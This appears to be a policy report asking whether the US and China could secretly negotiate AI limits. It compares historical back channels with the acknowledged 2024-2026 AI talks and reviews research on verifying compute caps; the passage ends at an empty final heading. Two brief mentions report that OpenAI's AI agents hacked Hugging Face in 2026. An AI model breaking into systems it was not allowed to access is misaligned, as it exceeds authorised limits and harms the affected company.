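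Even the announcement on 20 May didn't reveal the channel. Reporters, including Marvin Kalb of CBS, credited Smith and Semenov. Kissinger later told Nixon that he couldn't correct them without mentioning Dobrynin and embarrassing the officials he hadn't told about the channel. The allies were no better informed. Smith's record of the days before the announcement, published by the State Department, shows that he expected NATO's council to react badly to the procedure and suggested telling Britain and Japan in advance.

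The walk in the woods became public after six months, when the *New York Times* reported in January 1983 that Nitze and Kvitsinsky had bargained privately and described what they had proposed. Until then, outsiders had known only that the official talks in Geneva were deadlocked. The report was more informative than the early reports about Iran, but it could not help anyone predict whether the plan would succeed, because both governments had already rejected it.

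No report of the Libyan talks is known to have been published during the nine months they lasted. The British and Americans were nearly discovered when Ehud Barak walked into their hotel, and teams of foreign experts later spent more than three weeks inside Libya. The public could see that Libya wanted better relations. In August 2003 it accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to pay compensation, and on 12 September the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. But most observers could explain Libya's actions by its wish to end the sanctions. The United States abstained in the vote and publicly cited Libya's pursuit of banned weapons as a concern, days after Kappes and Allen had discussed those weapons with Gaddafi.

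### Signals and false alarms

Signals are much easier to find in hindsight. Someone who knows about the secret channel will notice that Secretary of State John Kerry visited Oman in May 2013, but may forget how many other countries he visited that year without any hidden purpose. A fair test would list the signals beforehand and count how often they appear in periods with and without secret talks. No such count is available for these cases, so the frequencies below are rough judgements.

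Unexplained travel is common among senior officials, who often hide their movements for security. President Bush flew secretly to Baghdad in November 2003 to eat Thanksgiving dinner with American soldiers, not to negotiate. Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, caused a false alarm in August 2019 when he landed unexpectedly in Biarritz, France, during a summit that President Trump was attending. He talked to the French and left without meeting the Americans. Planes in Muscat were also ambiguous, because American forces had used bases in Oman since the 1980s. Israel probably learned more from the planes because it had other intelligence to compare them with. Some travel connected to secret talks also has a good public explanation, as when Dobrynin went to Moscow around the time of the Party Congress in 1971.

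A new mediator is weak evidence of secret talks between governments that don't have diplomatic relations, since other countries often offer to help. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, went to Tehran in June 2019 to mediate, but Khamenei refused to answer the message Abe brought from Trump. Oman was a more likely mediator than most because it had already helped free the American hikers. Solomon and Lee report that Sultan Qaboos travelled to Tehran days after Rouhani's inauguration and emphasised that the White House wanted direct talks. A few weeks earlier, however, a journalist quoted in Iran Watch's *Daily Press Briefing by Spokesperson Jen Psaki (Excerpts)* (2013) had asked what role Iraq would play in possible direct talks. Anyone who followed that lead would have been right to suspect American contacts with Iran but wrong about the mediator.

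Softer official language was an especially poor sign of the secret talks with Iran. Obama publicly offered to talk to Iran in 2009, but the secret meetings in Oman began two or three years later. Khamenei publicly rejected direct talks just before the March 2013 meeting. That August, a visiting UN official was struck by how much the tone of Iranian diplomats had improved. But Iran had just changed presidents, which would explain the new tone even without secret talks. Governments that talk in secret also have a reason to sound tough in public, as the United States did about Libya.

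A sudden change of position in the formal talks can be more revealing, but usually only to the negotiators. In May 1971 Semenov surprised Smith by offering a compromise that resembled Kissinger's secret proposal. In Geneva in 2013, a diplomat complained that the Americans had arrived with an almost complete "American Text", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gulan Media. The public could at least see that those talks were moving fast after years of stalemate. However, governments also change position for other reasons. Nobody has found a secret deal behind the Soviet Union's sudden agreement in March 1971 to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, though an observer at the time might have suspected one.

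Carefully worded denials can be informative in what they leave out, as Vietor's statement of October 2012 was. On 17 November 2013, a report on Israel's Channel 10 again named Jarrett as the secret envoy. In The Hill's *WH derides report of ‘secret’ Iran talks*, the White House spokeswoman Bernadette Meehan denies only that Jarrett was involved. Her failure to deny the talks themselves was a useful clue, but a reader who also suspected her of protecting Jarrett would have been misled. The chief American nuclear negotiator, Wendy Sherman, later told Congress that she had never discussed Iran with Jarrett, according to the NZ Herald.

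Salehi and Nuland, however, flatly denied government talks, so a denial without a loophole doesn't show that nothing is happening. When Rosen asked in December 2013 whether it was State Department policy to lie to protect secret negotiations, Nuland's successor, Jen Psaki, replied that "there are times where diplomacy needs privacy in order to progress". In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Calls on IG to Investigate Altered Iran Video* (2016), the chairman, Ed Royce, called this a tacit admission of concealment. He wanted an investigation because an official had ordered the exchange cut from the department's video of the briefing. Vague answers are also routine when there is nothing to hide. For example, the US Navy has long refused to confirm or deny that particular ships carry nuclear weapons, so it gives the same answer whether or not a ship carries them.

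Complaints from allies or excluded officials can be the most specific signal, but people can't complain about talks they don't know about. Rogers and Smith found out about the SALT channel only the day before the announcement. Members of Congress protested about the Iranian channel in December 2013, after it had become public. The NZ Herald reported that Talwar told Senator Marco Rubio he didn't believe any member had been briefed.

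The Israeli ministers' briefings were more useful because the ministers specifically said, before the disclosure, that a direct channel existed behind the six-power talks. General complaints were much weaker evidence, because Netanyahu also opposed the deal being negotiated openly in Geneva. Israeli fears could also prove wrong. When Zarif appeared in Biarritz in 2019, Netanyahu tried to reach Trump to talk him out of a meeting that never happened. Several reports based on Israeli officials, such as those in *Yediot Ahronot* and on Channel 10, may have come from the same few people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

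### How often were hidden talks reported in time?

A credible report appeared during the talks in only one of the five cases, Iran (20 percent). Iran would still count because of the *Wall Street Journal* report of November 2013, even if the *Times* report of October 2012 were considered too inaccurate.

Five cases are too few to establish a precise rate. The usual margin-of-error formula works badly with so small a sample, but an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval can be calculated directly. If 72 percent of all hidden channels were reported in time, a random sample of five would include at most one such channel only about 2.5 percent of the time, so 72 percent is the upper end of the 95 percent interval. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower end of about 0.5 percent.

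| What is counted | Share reported | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credible report while the talks were going on | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.5–72% |
| The same, without the Cuban case | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.6–81% |
| The same, landmark agreements only | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0.8–91% |
| Adding the walk in the woods, reported after it failed | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5–85% |

The Cuban case may not be a fair test, because the settlement came only a day after the private offer and reporters had hardly any time to learn of the offer. The fourth count overstates what forecasters could have used, because a report published after talks have failed gives no advance warning.

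The intervals assume that the five cases are a random sample of all hidden talks, which they aren't. Talks that reporters never exposed are more likely to be missing from the record, so the true share that reporters exposed is probably lower than these cases suggest.

Whether outsiders find out about secret talks also depends on how long the talks last and how many people know of them. Kissinger needed about four months to reach the understanding of May 1971, and very few Americans knew what he was doing. The Iranian channel lasted more than a year, required Omani help and eventually involved many of the officials working on the public negotiations. It was the longest of the five and the only one reporters exposed in time.

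## What talks on AI are known to have taken place?

American and Chinese officials have held acknowledged talks about AI since May 2024. By early December 2026 the talks had produced a regular dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a shared position on human control of nuclear weapons. American officials have also described a wider understanding about military decisions. None of these results restricts how either country develops AI.

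| Date and place | Result | Left undefined | Limits anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Exchange of views | Whether to meet again | No |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how to check it | One military use, in principle |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | New talks, and a planned protocol against misuse by non-state groups | What the protocol would require | No |
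| 20 September 2026, New York | Discussion of a US proposal for alerts about AI incidents | Which incidents | No |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | The SI Dialogue and an incident channel | What triggers an alert and what follows it | No |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans should be involved in military decisions | Whether this means all decisions or only major ones | Some military uses, in principle |

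### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they didn't expect joint results and wouldn't bargain over their technology restrictions. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to the restrictions. Nobody reported a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

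Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The agreement required no policy change from the United States, which had adopted a similar policy on its own in 2022. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so the statement was a bigger step for China.

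The two leaders didn't define human control. Suppose an AI system classifies radar data as evidence of an incoming attack and recommends a launch, and a president has six minutes to approve it. A human makes the decision, but based only on the system's output. The Lima statement doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other's command system does.

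### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The governments took up AI again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), Reuters reported that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same report that the United States had to keep its lead and didn't want to stifle innovation.

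Specialists disagreed about how much this was worth. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. The doubts were reasonable, at least about the protocol, which isn't among the results the two governments announced in September.

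On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. During a round of trade talks, they discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first between their economic teams, but their diplomats had already met about AI in Geneva two years earlier.

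Bessent spoke about the meeting almost immediately. On 21 September, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that he had told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results. The seventh result establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought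 the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The American version differs mainly in vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Neither government has explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would tell each other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that officials hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether Washington would have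 to use the channel to tell Beijing about such a break-in, or only about one that affected China.

Some Chinese participants wanted to settle these questions in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues next. The account suggested agreeing on grades of risk and on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also proposed consequences for a country that failed to report. Such a reporting duty would be more demanding than anything Bessent has described in public, but it would not limit the building of systems that cause accidents.

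### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either government to act on what it learns.

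Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quoted him describing the agreement in three different ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

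These wordings would permit different things. If a general approved an operation in which 500 drones chose their own targets, it would satisfy the last wording, because a human was involved in launching it. It might not satisfy the first, because the drones would make hundreds of further decisions about whom to attack. A written text could resolve this, but neither government has published one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

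It is also uncertain whether China would describe the result the same way. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. It may have left out a point that both leaders accepted, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into something more specific. The 2024 Lima statement is firmer because both governments reported the point about nuclear weapons.

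On 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to work out safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Shared rules could eventually include limits. But Bessent, speaking the same day, described only the military understanding and other safeguards, so Trump was probably referring to the existing dialogue.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the session as due. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still gave November as the date of the next exchange. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared since. The leaders' meeting most likely replaced it, since Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, and both he and He Lifeng travelled there. The officials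 could also have met without announcing it, or postponed the session.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce there. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for that meeting.

### What Washington and Beijing have asked for

Trump repeatedly rejected global rules for AI while his Treasury secretary was negotiating with China about it. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before he appeared with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that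 the administration's public posture and private diplomacy didn't fully match. Trump hadn't changed his mind by the Shenzhen summit, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two positions are largely compatible. Trump was objecting to worldwide regulation, while Bessent proposed that two governments warn each other about accidents and compare their testing methods, which would not oblige an American company to do anything. Bessent also kept insisting on the American lead. After Shenzhen he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. His diplomacy was not very private, since he described most of it on television.

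Xi has sounded more cooperative. At the White House, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to Xinhua's account of the talks, he also said they should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse. Trump had claimed that morning that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", which is hard to reconcile with Xi's remarks. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

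But Xi hasn't publicly offered to limit what Chinese companies build. According to Roytburg, one of his main requests in Washington was looser American controls on advanced chips, which would help those companies build more. China also has reason to distrust limits proposed by the country that is ahead. When American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI development, the idea "did not go over well in China", NPR reported. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted that the disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen.

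The most ambitious public proposals have therefore come from outside both governments. On 23 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with the alerts. Abiri argued in Caixin that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

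In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that it would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The negotiation is only planned, and the compact's terms don't yet exist.

### Unofficial talks

Chinese experts and Western AI companies met privately before the governments held their first talks on AI. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had taken part in two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, which covered the risks of AI and possible technical cooperation on safety.

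The public learned of the first meeting about six months after it took place. According to the newspaper, the American, British and Chinese governments already knew. The meetings were Track II talks, not a back channel, but they show that discussions of AI safety across this divide can go unreported for months, even when several organisations and three governments know about them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much more open. Leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, take part, and the participants publish a statement after each meeting. The series began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Six months later, in Venice, they called for an international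 body that would get countries to adopt minimum safety measures, including registering models. A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in July 2025.

The scientists' proposals go well beyond what the governments have accepted. Neither side has described the SI Dialogue as requiring registration or forbidding any kind of system. The Venice statement called for countries to prepare for AI emergencies together, and the incident channel is a small step in that direction. But anyone worried about accidents might think of a hotline, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials got the idea from scientists.

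Several participants in more recent talks spoke to NPR in September 2026. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, had joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and found them "very substantive". She heard both sides express a sense of shared vulnerability. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, had noticed Chinese participants become more willing to talk even though they considered themselves behind. Americans still tended to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese tended to worry about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware.

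Shanahan also said that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track II dialogue on the same subject. The dates are consistent with his claim. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had been running an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, so Chinese officials could have been familiar with the idea for some time by November 2024.

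The phrase "only possible" still overstates the role of the unofficial talks. The United States already had the policy and had publicly asked China to match it, and officials had discussed AI in Geneva. Xi may have agreed because he gave up little by doing so and it gave a departing president a success. Shanahan took part in Track II, so, like the scientists who wrote the history of Pugwash, he has reason to value talks he joined. The unofficial talks probably made the statement easier to reach, but nobody has published evidence of how China decided to accept it.

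Sarah Beran's example is better documented, though it isn't about AI. She was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after China cut off military talks in 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beran told NPR that her side used unofficial meetings, known as Track II, to float ideas about how the military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated the details through formal channels, and Biden and Xi approved the resumption in November 2023. This is an official's account of her own government using unofficial meetings to test an offer. The US could test a limit on AI in the same way, and outsiders couldn't tell the meeting from any other expert conference.

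Scott Kennedy, who takes part in such talks for a Washington think tank, made more modest claims for them. He said they help each side understand the other's red lines and can buy time, but cannot replace government leadership.

### How visible were the 2026 talks in advance?

The public usually knew that officials would meet but knew much less about what they would agree to. In this report's terms, the known official talks of 2026 were closed rather than hidden.

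After the May summit, DigiChina's specialists were already looking ahead to a leaders' meeting in September. On 18 September, six days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, NPR reported that they would discuss AI. The press reported the New York meeting within a day. Bessent announced the Shenzhen talks on 21 September, 59 days before the leaders met there.

The results came with less warning. Bessent made the incident channel public only a few days before the leaders approved it. His 10 November speech hinted at what he would announce after Shenzhen by mentioning human judgment, but it didn't mention an understanding about military decisions. The experts in NPR's report thought the Washington summit was unlikely to change the dynamic between the two countries. They may have been right about the larger rivalry, but a week later the governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel.

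This record shows that both governments have been willing to acknowledge talks on AI, and even to publicize them, though it leaves out any undisclosed meetings. Unlike Washington and Tehran before 2013, neither has treated meeting the other as an embarrassment.

### What nobody has reported

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public report that the incident channel is working, and no published text of the Shenzhen understanding.

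There are also no public reports that American and Chinese officials are negotiating binding limits on developing or deploying AI, that a draft agreement exists, or that delegations have been instructed to write one. Nor are there public reports that either government has proposed to the other a cap on the computing power or abilities of AI models, a pause in developing them, or inspections to verify such restrictions.

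## Does the record of nuclear diplomacy carry over to AI?

The nuclear record is a better guide to how secret talks on AI might start than to how they would finish. American and Chinese officials could discuss limits on AI in private at least as easily as Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed missiles. Turning that discussion into a working agreement would be harder to hide, because private companies own the technology and engineers are still developing the tools for checking compliance.

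The table sets out how AI differs from the nuclear cases. Its entries are judgements.

| Difference | Are hidden talks more likely? | Are they easier to conceal? | Are they more likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies own the technology | Slightly less | Harder once companies are consulted | Less |
| Two governments could settle the main terms | More | Easier | More, at least at first |
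| The technology changes faster | Unclear | Easier if the talks are short | Less |
| Leaks and flight tracking | Slightly less | Harder, except for officials who already meet | Little effect |
| Leaders rely on a few envoys | More | Easier | Faster, but with more risk of mistakes |
| Verification tools are unfinished | Slightly less | Talks are easy to hide, installing equipment is not | Less |

### Companies and their employees

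Governments owned the missiles they bargained over, so Kissinger could offer a freeze without asking anyone outside the White House. Private companies train and own the leading American AI models, and they employ most of the people who could judge whether a proposed limit makes sense. A negotiator who did not consult them might make the same kind of mistake Kissinger made over submarines.

Consulting the companies would bring in many people who already argue about this subject in public. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after the company's AI agents hacked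 Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Some of these people would keep a negotiation secret to protect it, but any of them could leak it.

Governments could still agree on a principle first and tell the companies later. The US government can also make companies comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks because of export controls. Private ownership would therefore probably hinder the progress of secret talks more than it would keep them from starting.

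### How many governments would have to agree?

Few governments control the supply of advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the specialised memory. The United States and China could settle the main terms and then approach the other governments, much as Washington and Moscow did with the Nonproliferation Treaty.

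This favours secret talks, which are easier to arrange between two governments than among twenty. But the advantage may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if dangerous systems come to need less computing power, more countries and companies will be able to break an agreement.

### Faster change

After Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main numbers for SALT II, their governments took more than four years to finish the treaty. An AI agreement that took as long might regulate models that nobody used any more. This is a reason to keep talks short and involve few people, which also makes the talks easier to hide.

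But the terms of an AI agreement would also become outdated quickly. Suppose two governments cap the computing power used to train a model, and two years later better methods produce the same abilities with a tenth of that power. The cap would still be in force but would no longer prevent much. The governments would have to keep revising it, which is easier in a permanent, acknowledged forum than in a back channel.

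### Leaks, flights and trusted envoys

Secret diplomacy has continued even though hobbyists can now follow many aircraft by the signals they broadcast. In December 2018, for example, an English plane-spotter photographed Air Force One on its way to Iraq before the White House had announced the trip. William Burns, who had led the secret talks with Iran, still made a secret trip to Beijing as CIA director in May 2023, which the *Financial Times* reported the following month. In October 2025 President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff worked privately with a Russian envoy in Miami on a plan to end the war in Ukraine. Journalists revealed the plan less than a month later.

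Both of these secrets came out much faster than the Iranian channel did. Somebody exposed both, so they can't show how many similar contacts stayed secret. Flight tracking reveals little about officials who already meet openly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have a public reason to travel whenever they discuss trade. Officials can also use a secure video link without travelling.

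Trump relies on a few envoys, much as Nixon relied on Kissinger. This limits how many people know about the talks and gives the envoys direct access to the president. It also leaves fewer specialists to notice a bad concession, which is a serious problem when a limit depends on technical definitions. Trump and Bessent both like to announce progress, so they might not keep a success quiet for long. But Nixon also wanted credit, and he kept his channel secret for four months before announcing the result.

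### Why governments refuse inspections

Rivals could often save a great deal of money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting country how to attack. A country facing that risk refuses the inspection, and its rival won't sign without one.

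In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. Success also reveals the programme, so cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). The first state keeps its promise not to arm if this probability times its loss from the deal collapsing is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating.

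Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deal is worth 10 to the state, a new weapon would be worth 50, and a secret programme costs 1. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. To deter cheating, monitoring must then catch an unsuccessful programme at least a third of the time. If faster technology doubles the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected gain rises to 9 and the required detection rate rises to about 88 percent.

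Openness also has an upper limit. Beyond some level, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons of its own, than keep the deal. If that level corresponds to a detection rate of 60 percent, a deal is possible with the slower technology but not with the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, because the inspected state could open up as much as the deal required.

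Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had concealed the weapons. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

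Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces. To verify such limits, inspectors would have had to examine factories that could switch from making civilian aircraft to military ones, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks were.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that better satellites explain why SALT succeeded after talks to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Negotiators later found a narrower method, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

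These three arms races are important because they account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and their share of spending doesn't measure their share of failed negotiations. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the earlier question of why adversaries would negotiate at all. Governments also sometimes accept limits that nobody can verify, as they did with biological weapons, when they think secret cheating wouldn't threaten them much. The trade-off probably explains many failures, particularly over weapons that governments consider decisive.

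### Checking what a data centre does

The trade-off looks severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when a weapon resembles civilian goods and is kept close to other secrets. One data centre can run a customer-service chatbot and a model for planning cyberattacks on the same chips. Checking which one is running may require access to code and data that a company or an army wants to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes from this theory that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but that limits on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might still work. Military systems are especially difficult to control, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites software's intangibility, rapid development and overlap with civilian uses as reasons.

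Locating large data centres is the easier part. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has identified sites holding just 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

For the harder part, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a system that would reveal whether a country had followed the rules and little else:

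1. Equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the data without revealing them.
2. The country later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the string and run the agreed tests.
4. Both countries see only the results.

China could then show Washington that a training run had stayed below a cap without handing over the model. The INF sensor relied on a similar idea.

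Researchers are already working on the parts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed devices that would record such strings for everything entering or leaving a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. Its measurements include training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users.

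Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data without revealing the data to each other. But Harack doubts that the security features of existing chips would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

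### How much could governments prepare in secret?

Governments could do much of the early work unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work to need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could also begin at once if governments allowed access, but that most other methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but cites a judgement that the most demanding kind, designed to detect active deception, isn't yet feasible.

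Installing equipment in data centres across two countries would be much harder to hide. New features inside the chips might require help from Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to spread. External devices could be ready sooner, perhaps within months. Even so, Harack and colleagues say serious work would have to begin at least a year before full verification.

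Governments could announce a deal before doing this visible work. Two governments could agree on a cap in secret, announce it, and then spend two years installing equipment before it took effect. They could also start with something satellites can already check, such as a limit on building very large data centres. SALT did this by limiting what satellites could count. With the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, governments held publicly known talks for decades and agreed only after they had solved verification. The public would therefore almost certainly get some warning before a verified cap on AI training took effect, but perhaps none before the two governments announced it.

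Most technical work on verification can also be explained by something other than preparation for a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by live video to confirm that restricted chips are where they should be, but warns that a company could fake the video with AI. An American agency could develop such inspections to catch smugglers, and the same methods would later help to verify a treaty. A neutral data centre built jointly by the United States and China would be much stronger evidence of preparation for a treaty, because it is hard to think of another reason to build one.

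### Could the SI Dialogue hide a second negotiation?

When Kissinger made his offer in January 1971, American and Soviet delegations had been negotiating openly for more than a year. The SI Dialogue could provide similar cover for secret talks. Bessent and He Lifeng could spend a morning with their delegations discussing tariffs and incident alerts, then talk alone for twenty minutes about capping the size of training runs. Both governments could truthfully describe the day as a candid exchange on trade and AI.

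The dialogue is a plausible first step towards limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China set up secure communication channels and invest in verification before they negotiate limits. But two governments that wanted only a hotline would begin the same way, so the dialogue doesn't show whether private bargaining over limits is under way.

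The comparison with SALT is also imperfect because the SALT delegations already had the job of limiting missiles, so the private channel helped with a publicly known negotiation. The SI Dialogue's published purpose is to exchange views. Officials bargaining over limits would have to take up a subject that neither government has acknowledged discussing. They might want to hide this from Congress, the companies or allies, but they would have less need to hide that they were meeting. Any open dialogue could conceal a second one, so that possibility alone is not evidence that this one does.

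### The case against hidden bargaining

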